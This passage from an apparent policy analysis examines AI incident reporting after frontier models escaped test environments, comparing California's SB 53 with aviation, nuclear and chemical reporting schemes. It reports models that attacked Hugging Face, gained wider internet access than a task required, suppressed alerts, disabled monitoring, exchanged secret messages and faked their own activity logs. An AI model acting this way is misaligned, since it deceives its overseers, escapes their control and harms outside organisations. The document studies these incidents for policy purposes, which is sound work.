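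Some of the gap may close with time. OpenAI's page grew from six reports to 19 in a month, and a company needs time to investigate before it publishes. But California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI refused to give the state detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

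### Which other developers have reported incidents?

By late July 2026, only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had publicly disclosed containment failures, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had reported nothing similar.

In Anthropic's best-known case, a researcher deliberately tested an early version of its Mythos model by challenging it to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then gained wider internet access than the task required. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, compares OpenAI's case with a similar one at Anthropic a few months earlier. Another Anthropic case, in which a test model submitted visa applications, became public later in 2026 and became the White House task force's first.

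It is less clear how much Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have disclosed since July. OpenAI noted in September that the industry had no common, explicit standards for disclosing such behaviour. One company may therefore describe an incident in a system card, another in a blog post and a third in a private message to a government, and no public list includes them all. The AI Incident Database collects reports about the Hugging Face attack, but it can only include incidents that somebody has already made public.

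OpenAI has suggested that its rivals have the same problem. Its spokesperson said that every major AI lab had identified the challenge behind the lawsuit (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI has an interest in saying so, and a company can recognise a risk without having had a serious incident. Still, it would be surprising if only two developers had seen their models misbehave during testing, since the others train similar systems and also give them difficult tasks.

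### What does a company's silence mean?

A developer that reports nothing may have had no incident, failed to detect one or decided not to disclose it. OpenAI failed to detect the wallet incident for more than two months, and it reportedly knew about the wiki for weeks but did not disclose it before outsiders did.

A simple example shows how little silence can prove. Suppose there are 100 developers and half of them have a serious incident in a given year. Half of those 50 notice it, and ten of the 25 that notice publish a report. The other 90 developers say nothing:

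| Why the developer is silent | Number of developers |
|---|---|
| It had no incident | 50 |
| It had an incident but did not notice | 25 |
| It noticed an incident but did not report it | 15 |

Of the 90 developers that reported nothing, 40 (44 per cent) had an incident. Before knowing whether a developer had reported, an outsider would have put the chance of an incident at 50 per cent, so a year without a report should reassure them only slightly.

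The numbers are invented, but the example helps explain why a company with many published incidents may not be the most dangerous. After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of records of its models' past behaviour, improved its tools for spotting misconduct, and then found incidents it had missed. A developer that never searched like this would have fewer incidents to report, even if its models behaved just as badly.

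The most careful companies may publish the most incidents, so ranking developers by that number could easily penalize the ones that monitor their models best. The selection problem is different in the simplest theories of disclosure, where the safest companies report and their reports make the industry look better than it is.

### What did disclosure cost OpenAI?

California opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and served it with a subpoena on 30 September. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that the subpoena followed a series of incidents. On 16 November the state sued, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. Duball also noted reports that the US Federal Trade Commission was stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

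California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and repay money it obtained improperly. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations it sued. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of customers OpenAI misled, and reach a much larger sum. Even so, court orders restricting how OpenAI tests its models could cost it more than the penalties.

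Notifying victims also carried legal risks, because an organisation may learn from a notice that it was harmed and whom to sue. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) described the company's growing legal exposure after it had alerted more than 100 organisations.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) had anticipated this problem in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, arguing that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report the Hugging Face incident. Its account gave critics many new questions to ask, which a developer that said nothing about a similar incident would not have had to answer.

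The lawsuit gives their argument some support. According to Boone, Attorney General Rob Bonta cited OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, as well as OpenAI research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. These publications could help other developers make their models safer, but they also helped California make its case against OpenAI. A rival that kept the same findings private would not have given the state this material.

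The opposing view is that the law punishes a company for what it did rather than for disclosing it. California mainly accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignoring warning signs and assuring the public that its controls were strict. If those accusations are true, publishing a thorough report afterwards should not absolve OpenAI. California also accuses OpenAI of being too secretive, so on the state's account more candour would have helped the company.

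Both views are partly right. OpenAI would probably have faced an investigation over the Hugging Face attack even without its technical report, because the victim had gone public and law enforcement already knew. But the concern about scrutiny is more persuasive for incidents that only OpenAI knew about. Companies that reported carbon nanotubes to EPA's voluntary programme faced a milder version of this problem, because their reports sometimes revealed that they might have missed a required notice.

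A developer deciding whether to report such an incident has to consider how likely others are to find out. Suppose reporting it would lead to $10 million in legal costs, while hiding it would cost $30 million if somebody exposed it and nothing otherwise. Hiding it is cheaper on average unless the chance of exposure is above one in three. Heavier penalties for concealment or lighter treatment of companies that report promptly would lower that threshold.

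Disclosing incidents can also earn a company goodwill. On 20 July, a day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had left its test environment and posted material on the software site GitHub. OpenAI had paused its use of that model. On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for pausing the model and describing the problem in detail, although what it described worried him. Such praise may matter to a company trying to recruit safety researchers, but it is a small reward compared with the cost of a lawsuit.

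### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

By early October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. Duball reports that one of them confirmed being OpenAI's point of contact with METR and Redwood Research during the review of the Hugging Face incident. The dismissals raised doubts about how freely employees could talk to the outsiders who were supposed to check the company's account.

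OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on. But the employee who dealt with METR and Redwood could hardly have done that job without sharing some information with them.

Outsiders cannot judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared and what permission they had. OpenAI had legitimate reasons to control some of the information. For instance, details of an unfixed security flaw could help an attacker, and an affected company might have supplied evidence in confidence. But a developer could also use confidentiality rules to keep embarrassing findings from its evaluators. METR and Redwood had published their report in August, so the dismissals do not show that OpenAI suppressed it.

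The dismissals may discourage future reporting whether or not they were justified. An employee who sees three colleagues lose their jobs over contacts with evaluators may ask for permission before answering a routine question, or not answer it at all. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing clear rules on what its staff may tell an evaluator without approval.

### What can outsiders detect?

Frontier developers face scrutiny that nanomaterial companies mostly avoided, because AI incidents can leave records that outsiders can examine. A worker who inhales a harmful powder may not become ill for years, and may then be unable to prove which product caused the illness. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The German wiki's edit history preserved the agents' posts even after somebody deleted the pages.

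Outside detection makes a developer's silence slightly better evidence that it had no incident. In the earlier example, 40 of the 90 silent developers (44 per cent) had an incident. If outsiders exposed half of those 40, there would be no reports about the other 70 developers, 20 of whom (29 per cent) had an incident. Outside detection also makes hiding an incident riskier, so some companies may report before somebody else does.

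But victims can only report what they notice, and they may not know whom to blame. When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it could not identify the model behind it. Many of the 100 organisations that OpenAI notified probably had not realised that its models were responsible, or the notices would have been largely unnecessary. The public learned about the hospital-bed data from OpenAI, not from the government whose website the model had accessed.

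Outsiders are also unlikely to notice an incident that stays inside a company. One of OpenAI's first six reports described agents that used an internal software store to exchange messages and ask one another for help. No customer or website owner could have discovered this, but it was an important warning because similar behaviour preceded the Hugging Face attack. A public record that relies on victims to report incidents will therefore include many harmful incidents but too few of the early signs that might have helped prevent them.

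Evaluators such as METR and Redwood can examine internal incidents only if the developer gives them access. They are better at checking incidents a company has admitted than at finding ones it has hidden. OpenAI invited them after the Hugging Face attack became public. EPA had no equivalent reviewers for most nanomaterial submissions, so outside review is still an improvement, at least for developers that agree to it.

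Employees are the people most likely to know about an incident that their company has not reported. The AI Incident Database lists a press report headlined "OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security", and California's complaint quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI staff about losing control of AI. But employees may not know about every incident. OpenAI's own security leaders did not understand the significance of warning signs that another team had seen in May. Employees who do know about an incident have to weigh the value of speaking up against the risk of losing their jobs.

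## What do the AI incident-reporting laws catch?

AI incident-reporting laws seem to have caught very little so far. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents. But a state official said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold. Three of the law's four incident categories apply only after an incident has done serious harm. Most failures that developers voluntarily disclosed in 2026 injured nobody, so few clearly fell under the law.

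### What does California require?

In the act's opening findings, the legislature wrote that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the act as an attempt to make years of company promises something the state can monitor and enforce.

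The incident-reporting rules are short. The table follows the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who must report? | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| To whom? | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
| How soon? | Within 15 days of discovering the incident; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
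| What goes in the report? | The date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model |
| What is the penalty? | Up to $1 million per violation, only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Can the public request a copy? | No |

A frontier developer with lower revenue has a legal duty to report but faces no fine under the act if it doesn't, so for that developer the law is much like a voluntary scheme.

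Even for large developers, the fine is small compared with what disclosure might cost. In the earlier example, reporting an incident costs $10 million and exposure after hiding it costs $30 million, so without a fine, reporting is cheaper when the chance of exposure is above 33 per cent. A $1 million fine lowers that threshold to 32 per cent (10 ÷ 31). Amendments had reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a September 2025 committee analysis for the California State Assembly. The original fine would have lowered the threshold to 25 per cent (10 ÷ 40). The current fine adds little to any other reasons companies may have to obey the law.

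Unlike most voluntary schemes, SB 53 covers models that companies use only internally. Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Arnold and Llerena warned that this kind of duty can backfire if the law sets no minimum standard, because a company can then report less by assessing less. The act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing such risks, but each developer writes its own.

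Cal OES may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From January 2027 it must also produce an annual summary that does not identify the companies. If only one or two developers report in a year, Cal OES may have to leave out most of the detail to keep them anonymous.

The act bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so it is not clear that the protection would have helped the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed over their contacts with evaluators.

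New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, according to Arnold and Llerena. CalMatters (2025) had reported that New York would rewrite its law largely to match California's wording. The shared definition lets developers classify incidents one way instead of three, but none of the three laws covers an incident that falls outside it.

### Which incidents count?

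California's definition covers four kinds of incident:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

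A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

These thresholds leave gaps. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category unless someone was hurt as a result. On a plain reading, a developer would also not have to report that its model had helped a terrorist make a chemical weapon that killed 40 people. The death toll is too low for the second category, and nobody lost control of the model or stole its weights.

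The legislature chose this threshold late in the process. The Assembly analysis shows that amendments narrowed some of the categories to cases of actual harm. Arnold and Llerena objected that governments would want to hear about dangerous failures before mass harm occurs, and that officials would learn little from a law covering only disasters that they would not learn from the news.

### Did the attack on Hugging Face qualify?

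Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply. That category has several conditions, and an incident must meet all of them.

The first condition is that the models deceived OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was uncertain because the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They might have just used every available means to solve the task. The evidence became much stronger in August. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log almost certainly counts as deception, whether or not AI models have intentions.

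The deception must also have served to get around OpenAI's controls or monitoring. This condition is the easiest to meet, because activity logs are a monitoring tool and the isolated test environment was a control.

The next condition is that the incident happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Here, that behaviour is deceiving the developer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion probably did not apply. Arnold and Llerena also thought that the incident arguably met this condition. KQED, however, reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local describes the duty as covering incidents outside an evaluation. Anthropic's deliberate escape test of its Mythos model was much closer than OpenAI's test to what the law excludes.

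The last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena noted that the incident caused limited financial harm and no injuries, which is far below 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. They also noted that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions.

There is a reasonable case on the other side, because the act lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control as two of the routes to catastrophe, and this incident involved both. But the act does not specify how to measure the increase in risk or what baseline to use.

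The duty is easy to avoid because an incident must meet all four conditions. Suppose a company's lawyers think an incident has a 70 per cent chance of meeting each condition, and that the chances are independent. The chance of meeting all four is then 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. The lawyers could reasonably advise the company not to report, even though each condition on its own is probably met.

California's officials took the narrow view. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, agreed that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He did not say which condition the incident had not met. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied by listing the thresholds for computing power, spending, casualties and damage. Neither mentioned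 the deception category. OpenAI's witness said he could not yet give a definite legal classification of the incident.

Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports, so the public did not yet have the best evidence of deception. In September a Cal OES spokesperson defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That principle is sensible, but it does not explain why an attack that OpenAI's own models carried out, with falsified logs, should not be reportable.

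### Would a compulsory report have revealed more?

The AI incident-reporting laws probably don't catch much. If the law had applied, a report to Cal OES would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI announced the basic facts. The few items the law requires would have added little to that announcement.

Arnold and Llerena listed questions that officials would need to answer after such an incident, including how hard it was to escape from the test environment, what instructions the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar incidents had happened before. SB 53 does not require a developer to answer any of these, and its incident-reporting rules do not give Cal OES the power to demand answers. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under the law.

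But companies set the limits of voluntary accounts. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research examined only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded, two of the subjects a regulator would most want to know about.

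The duty to report also begins only when a developer discovers an incident. OpenAI didn't discover June's cryptocurrency-wallet incident until September, so if it had been a critical safety incident, OpenAI could have reported it then and still met the 15-day deadline. A developer could therefore avoid having to report incidents by not looking for them.

### What about the other incidents?

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Its witness at the August hearing said an outside company running the tests had left internet access open by mistake, although the models' instructions stated that there was none. The models operated on the assumption that they were still in an exercise.

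On that account, the models had not deceived Anthropic, so the fourth category would not apply. A model can therefore break into three organisations without its developer having to report it, provided the break-ins were mistakes and nobody was hurt. The witness added that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with smaller models, and she suggested that lawmakers consider whether the computing threshold was too high.

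Snow told the hearing that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all gained unauthorised access to other businesses' live systems in recent weeks. He acknowledged that the state knew about these incidents because the companies had voluntarily disclosed them to the public, not because of any legal duty to report.

### How many reports have governments received?

None of the three states appears to have published how many reports it has received. Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether Cal OES had received any through its online portal. He answered that the agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and gave no figure. California's first annual summary, due from January 2027, may include one.

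A total of zero reports would be as ambiguous as silence under a voluntary scheme, because developers might have decided that the law did not apply. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

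### What does the European Union require?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths and serious harm to health, as well as serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, even if nobody is hurt. A code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, gives them five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

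OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that the attack on Hugging Face fell below this threshold than below California's. It might still have disputed whether the breach was serious enough, or whether the duty covered a research prototype it had never released in Europe.

Arnold and Llerena expected that the AI Office would soon start receiving information that would also be useful to American officials. The EU can share this information with other countries if they sign confidentiality agreements, so American regulators might learn about an incident at a Californian company from the EU before the company tells them.

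### Who wants a wider duty?

In late August 2026, OpenAI publicly said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had originally opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The request partly served OpenAI's own interest, because a wider duty would force its competitors to make similar disclosures. That does not make it a bad idea, since a law that applies to everyone would remove some of the disadvantage of being candid.

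State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required the leading developers to undergo annual outside audits and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Nobody can test that claim, but the bill's audits might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment before the attack.

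Newsom has since moved towards tougher rules. In an executive order on 18 September, he asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. He also told agencies to speed up work on two new laws, one on organisations that verify the safety of AI systems and one on a state register of AI auditors.

The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says they would expand incident reporting, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and let the state order immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. They are not yet law, but Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*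 (Newsroom America, 2026).

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), took a more favourable view of SB 53, calling it a critical first step that would produce evidence for later policies. But it also said that California needed to make sure developers reported enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 has a basic problem as a source of evidence if it doesn't cover the most informative incident of its first year.

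Arnold and Llerena made the most specific proposals. They would require developers to report stolen weights and loss of control even when no harm followed. Developers would also have to report events that reveal unexpected capabilities or security failures, particularly in biology and cybersecurity. A regulator could adjust the categories as it learned which incidents mattered, and could investigate when a short report was not enough.

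Their main argument is that SB 53's present definition makes reporting depend on findings that a report should help officials reach. A developer often needs to investigate before it can establish whether a model was being deceptive or whether an incident shows greater catastrophic risk.

### What are the arguments against widening it?

A broad reporting duty could produce more reports than anyone could read. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If a developer had to report every attempt, Cal OES would receive many trivial reports and might miss the serious ones.

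The reporting work looks manageable if the law covers only actual losses of control. If OpenAI had to report 80 of them, and each report took 106 hours, which is EPA's estimate for a nanomaterial, the work would take about 8,500 hours, or roughly four people working for a year. That is a modest amount of work for OpenAI, but it could be a heavy burden for a small developer. Cal OES would also need staff with the expertise to understand the reports.

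Requiring fast reports can also pull a developer's best engineers away from containing a live incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first, followed by a full report once the incident is over. Less urgent incidents could go into periodic reports, where companies could combine them and remove identifying details.

A more serious objection is that a wider duty might discourage developers from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its three cases by searching old logs. If each discovery created a legal duty and possible evidence for a lawsuit, another company might not search. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring a minimum level of monitoring, or by treating companies more leniently when they find and report their own failures.

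Some opponents think states should not be writing these rules. Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing SB 1047 and that the federal government was better placed to regulate AI. Arnold and Llerena agree that Washington will often have to lead on national security, because states lack the expertise and resources. But the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

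Under SB 53, Cal OES can accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. The White House accord of September 2026 is far less strict, since it requires no reports to the government.

### Did lawmakers move faster than they did on nanomaterials?

California acted faster than EPA. SB 53 took effect about two and a half years after the first White House commitments in July 2023. EPA took nearly nine years to get from its voluntary programme to a final nanomaterial rule, and more than ten to reach the first reporting deadline.

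But this compares a state with a federal agency. California also acted quickly on nanomaterials. Less than a year after EPA launched its voluntary programme, the state required makers of carbon nanotubes to supply information. At the federal level, the two records look much more similar. By December 2026, almost three and a half years after the first White House commitments, the federal government was still relying on voluntary promises about AI. At the same point after launching its voluntary programme, EPA had a draft nanomaterial rule awaiting White House approval, and it remained there for another three years.

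California also got its law sooner by requiring less. Newsom vetoed the stronger bill, and the version he signed a year later had a higher threshold for reporting and no mandatory audits. If the state widens the reporting duty in 2027, it will have taken about three and a half years to get a law that covers an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

That attack may shorten the next stage. The governor's recommendations came out four months later and cite dozens of recent incidents. Nanomaterial regulators never had a comparable event to point to.

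### Is the threshold just another dispute over definitions?

In both fields, the company decides whether its own case meets the legal definition, and the regulator rarely sees the cases the company leaves out. Like California's deception category, EPA's nanomaterial rule applied only when several conditions were all met, so a company could avoid reporting by concluding that its material failed any one of them.

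The nanomaterial definitions relied at least partly on properties that can be measured. Two laboratories might get slightly different results for a powder's surface area, but they would be measuring the same thing. No instrument can measure how much an incident has increased the risk of catastrophe, so two honest lawyers could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

The French authorities could also test a new definition on existing declarations before adopting it, because their threshold was low enough to bring in many borderline cases. California's threshold is so high that Cal OES may have no reports to use this way.

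OpenAI's list of loss-of-control incidents could serve the same purpose if the company shared the details. California could then check how many of those incidents each proposed definition would cover, and how many trivial cases it would also include.

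## When has voluntary safety reporting worked?

Voluntary reporting has worked well in American aviation and nuclear power, and partly worked for ordinary industrial chemicals. Aviation workers send NASA about 10,000 safety reports a month. Every American nuclear plant operator reports its incidents to the others through an industry institute. Ten years before its nanomaterial programme, EPA persuaded chemical companies to promise safety data on 88 per cent of the high-volume chemicals it asked about. So the nanomaterial schemes must have failed for more specific reasons than being voluntary.

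### How does the aviation system work?

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control as they approached Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, and everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

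The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted a neutral body to collect such warnings. It chose NASA, which cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976, with FAA funding. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 53 per cent of the 8,846 reports NASA received in February 2026. The rest came from private pilots, flight attendants, controllers, mechanics and others.

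NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. Two analysts read it within five working days and decide how urgent it is.
2. If it describes a hazard, NASA can send a warning, without names, to whoever is able to fix the problem.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter for more detail.
4. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, as proof of filing, and destroys the original report.
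5. An anonymous version of the most useful reports goes into a public database.

Reporters also get limited protection from punishment. If the FAA finds that someone broke its rules, it will not fine them or suspend their certificate, provided that:

- the violation was accidental;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
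- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023. Nobody knows what share of incidents these reports cover, and their number is a poor measure of safety. NASA received 39 per cent fewer reports in 2020 than in 2019, presumably because the pandemic grounded so many flights. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) describes a drop from 210 to 146 monthly reports over half a year in a smaller aviation programme, which might reflect safer flying or less reporting.

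Incomplete coverage matters less here than it did for nanomaterials, because one report can be enough to reveal a hazard. For example, after NASA passed on a warning about Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge and move a painted marking that was hard to identify in bad weather. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Defra and EPA wanted to survey a whole industry, so each company that didn't report made their results less accurate.

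### Why do nuclear companies share their mistakes?

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 hurt the whole nuclear industry, and that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every organisation that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

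INPO requires its members to share their operating problems. Plants usually send a report within 50 days of an event, and INPO warns other plants that could have the same problem. Members must act on its most serious warnings, and INPO's inspectors check whether they have. In 2007, American plants were sending more than 2,000 entries a year, or 30 to 40 per plant. After one plant found cylinder damage that could have disabled an emergency generator, other plants were able to inspect their own generators before they failed.

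Much of the pressure to be candid comes from other operators. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities visits each plant. INPO then rates the plant from 1 to 5 and privately tells the utility's chief executive the score. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits INPO's success to private but highly critical reviews and the involvement of chief executives, rather than to penalties or public embarrassment.

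Insurance adds to the pressure on utilities. The industry's collective insurer can read INPO's evaluations, and a utility that INPO suspended would find it harder to get insurance. INPO said in 2007 that it had never needed to suspend anyone. Participation in INPO is still less voluntary than EPA's nanomaterial program was, because companies could ignore EPA's invitation without consequence.

The plants also have a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects them. INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, but if it learns of a defect that the law requires a utility to report, it must make sure the NRC is told.

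Safety and reliability have improved since INPO began. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median output was above 91 per cent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. These are INPO's own figures, and INPO's work can't explain all of the improvement, because regulation and equipment changed too. But *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attributed some of the fall in unexpected shutdowns to INPO's work.

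The main danger is that a regulator will use a successful voluntary scheme as an excuse to do less. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". Camacho reports that the NRC's chair is now justifying plans for fewer inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture.

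INPO is also having trouble recruiting newcomers. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another hoped to join, and several said they might. Many of these start-ups have never built a reactor, so they have not seen the benefits of membership and may regard it as red tape. The fact that all established operators belong to INPO is therefore weak evidence that new companies in a fast-moving industry will volunteer.

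### How did EPA do better with ordinary chemicals?

EPA's High Production Volume Challenge is the closest comparison with the nanomaterial programme. It involved the same agency, the same law and many of the same companies, including BASF, Dow and DuPont. EPA launched it in 1998 with two industry associations and Denison's organisation, Environmental Defense. The Challenge covered chemicals that companies made or imported at a rate of at least a million pounds a year. EPA had found that 43 per cent of these chemicals had no public data on basic toxicity.

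A company joined by "sponsoring" a chemical, which meant promising to publish a basic set of hazard data. It first summarised the existing studies and proposed how to fill any gaps. EPA and the public could comment before the company submitted its final data.

By July 2004, 401 companies and 103 consortia had signed up, according to EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program*. EPA counted 2,222 sponsored chemicals, including some that were not on its original list. Denison (2007), in *High Hopes, Low Marks*, counted only the 2,164 chemicals on the list that still needed an industry sponsor:

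| Stage reached by July 2007 | Chemicals | Share of 2,164 |
|---|---|---|
| A company had promised data | 1,899 | 88% |
| A company had made a first submission | 1,515 | 70% |
| A company had submitted what it considered final data | 959 | 44% |

The final data were due by the end of 2004, so more than half of the chemicals still lacked them two and a half years after the deadline. This is a warning against counting promises as participation, which is easy to do when companies sign AI commitments. Even so, 70 per cent of the chemicals had a first submission, more than twice the nanomaterial programme's 31 per cent coverage by chemical. These submissions were about hazards, the subject on which nanomaterial companies reported least.

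Of the roughly 11,600 existing studies that companies reported by 2004, 59 per cent had not been public before. EPA rightly called this a major success. The result also makes it more plausible that some nanomaterial companies had unpublished studies, although a new powder would usually have had far fewer than a chemical sold for decades.

The programme produced much less new testing. Companies proposed new tests for fewer than 10 per cent of the data points, and filled the rest with old studies or estimates from similar chemicals. Estimates can save money and spare animals, but companies often relied on them too heavily. EPA or Environmental Defense wanted more testing or information for 83 per cent of the submissions they reviewed. Quality also declined. The average grade Environmental Defense gave first submissions fell from 3.4 in 2001 to 1.8 in 2006, on a scale where an A is worth 4.

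EPA had said it would order tests on "orphan" chemicals that nobody sponsored. This gave companies a reason to volunteer, but the threat proved weak. EPA proposed a rule for 37 orphans in December 2000 and took more than five years to finish it. The final rule covered only 17, and EPA later dropped one, so the rule applied to just 16 of the 265 orphans that remained in 2007. *No orphan left behind* (Denison and Tracy, 2012) reported that EPA was still only proposing rules for the last 45 in January 2012.

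Most sponsors had to decide before they could know how slow EPA would be. Companies considering the nanomaterial programme in 2008 had seen what happened to the orphans, which may be partly why the prospect of regulation worried them less.

The chemical industry ran a less successful sequel itself. It covered 574 chemicals whose production had since passed a million pounds a year, and companies sponsored only 40 per cent of them, compared with 88 per cent in the original programme. The drop suggests that EPA's involvement mattered, though companies may also have tired of the work.

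### What did the successful schemes have in common?

No single design explains all three results. The aviation and nuclear schemes protected the people or companies that reported, but the chemical programme published nearly everything and sent it to the regulator. The table compares the schemes on five conditions that could encourage reporting.

| Condition | Aviation | Nuclear power | High-volume chemicals | US nanomaterials | Frontier AI |
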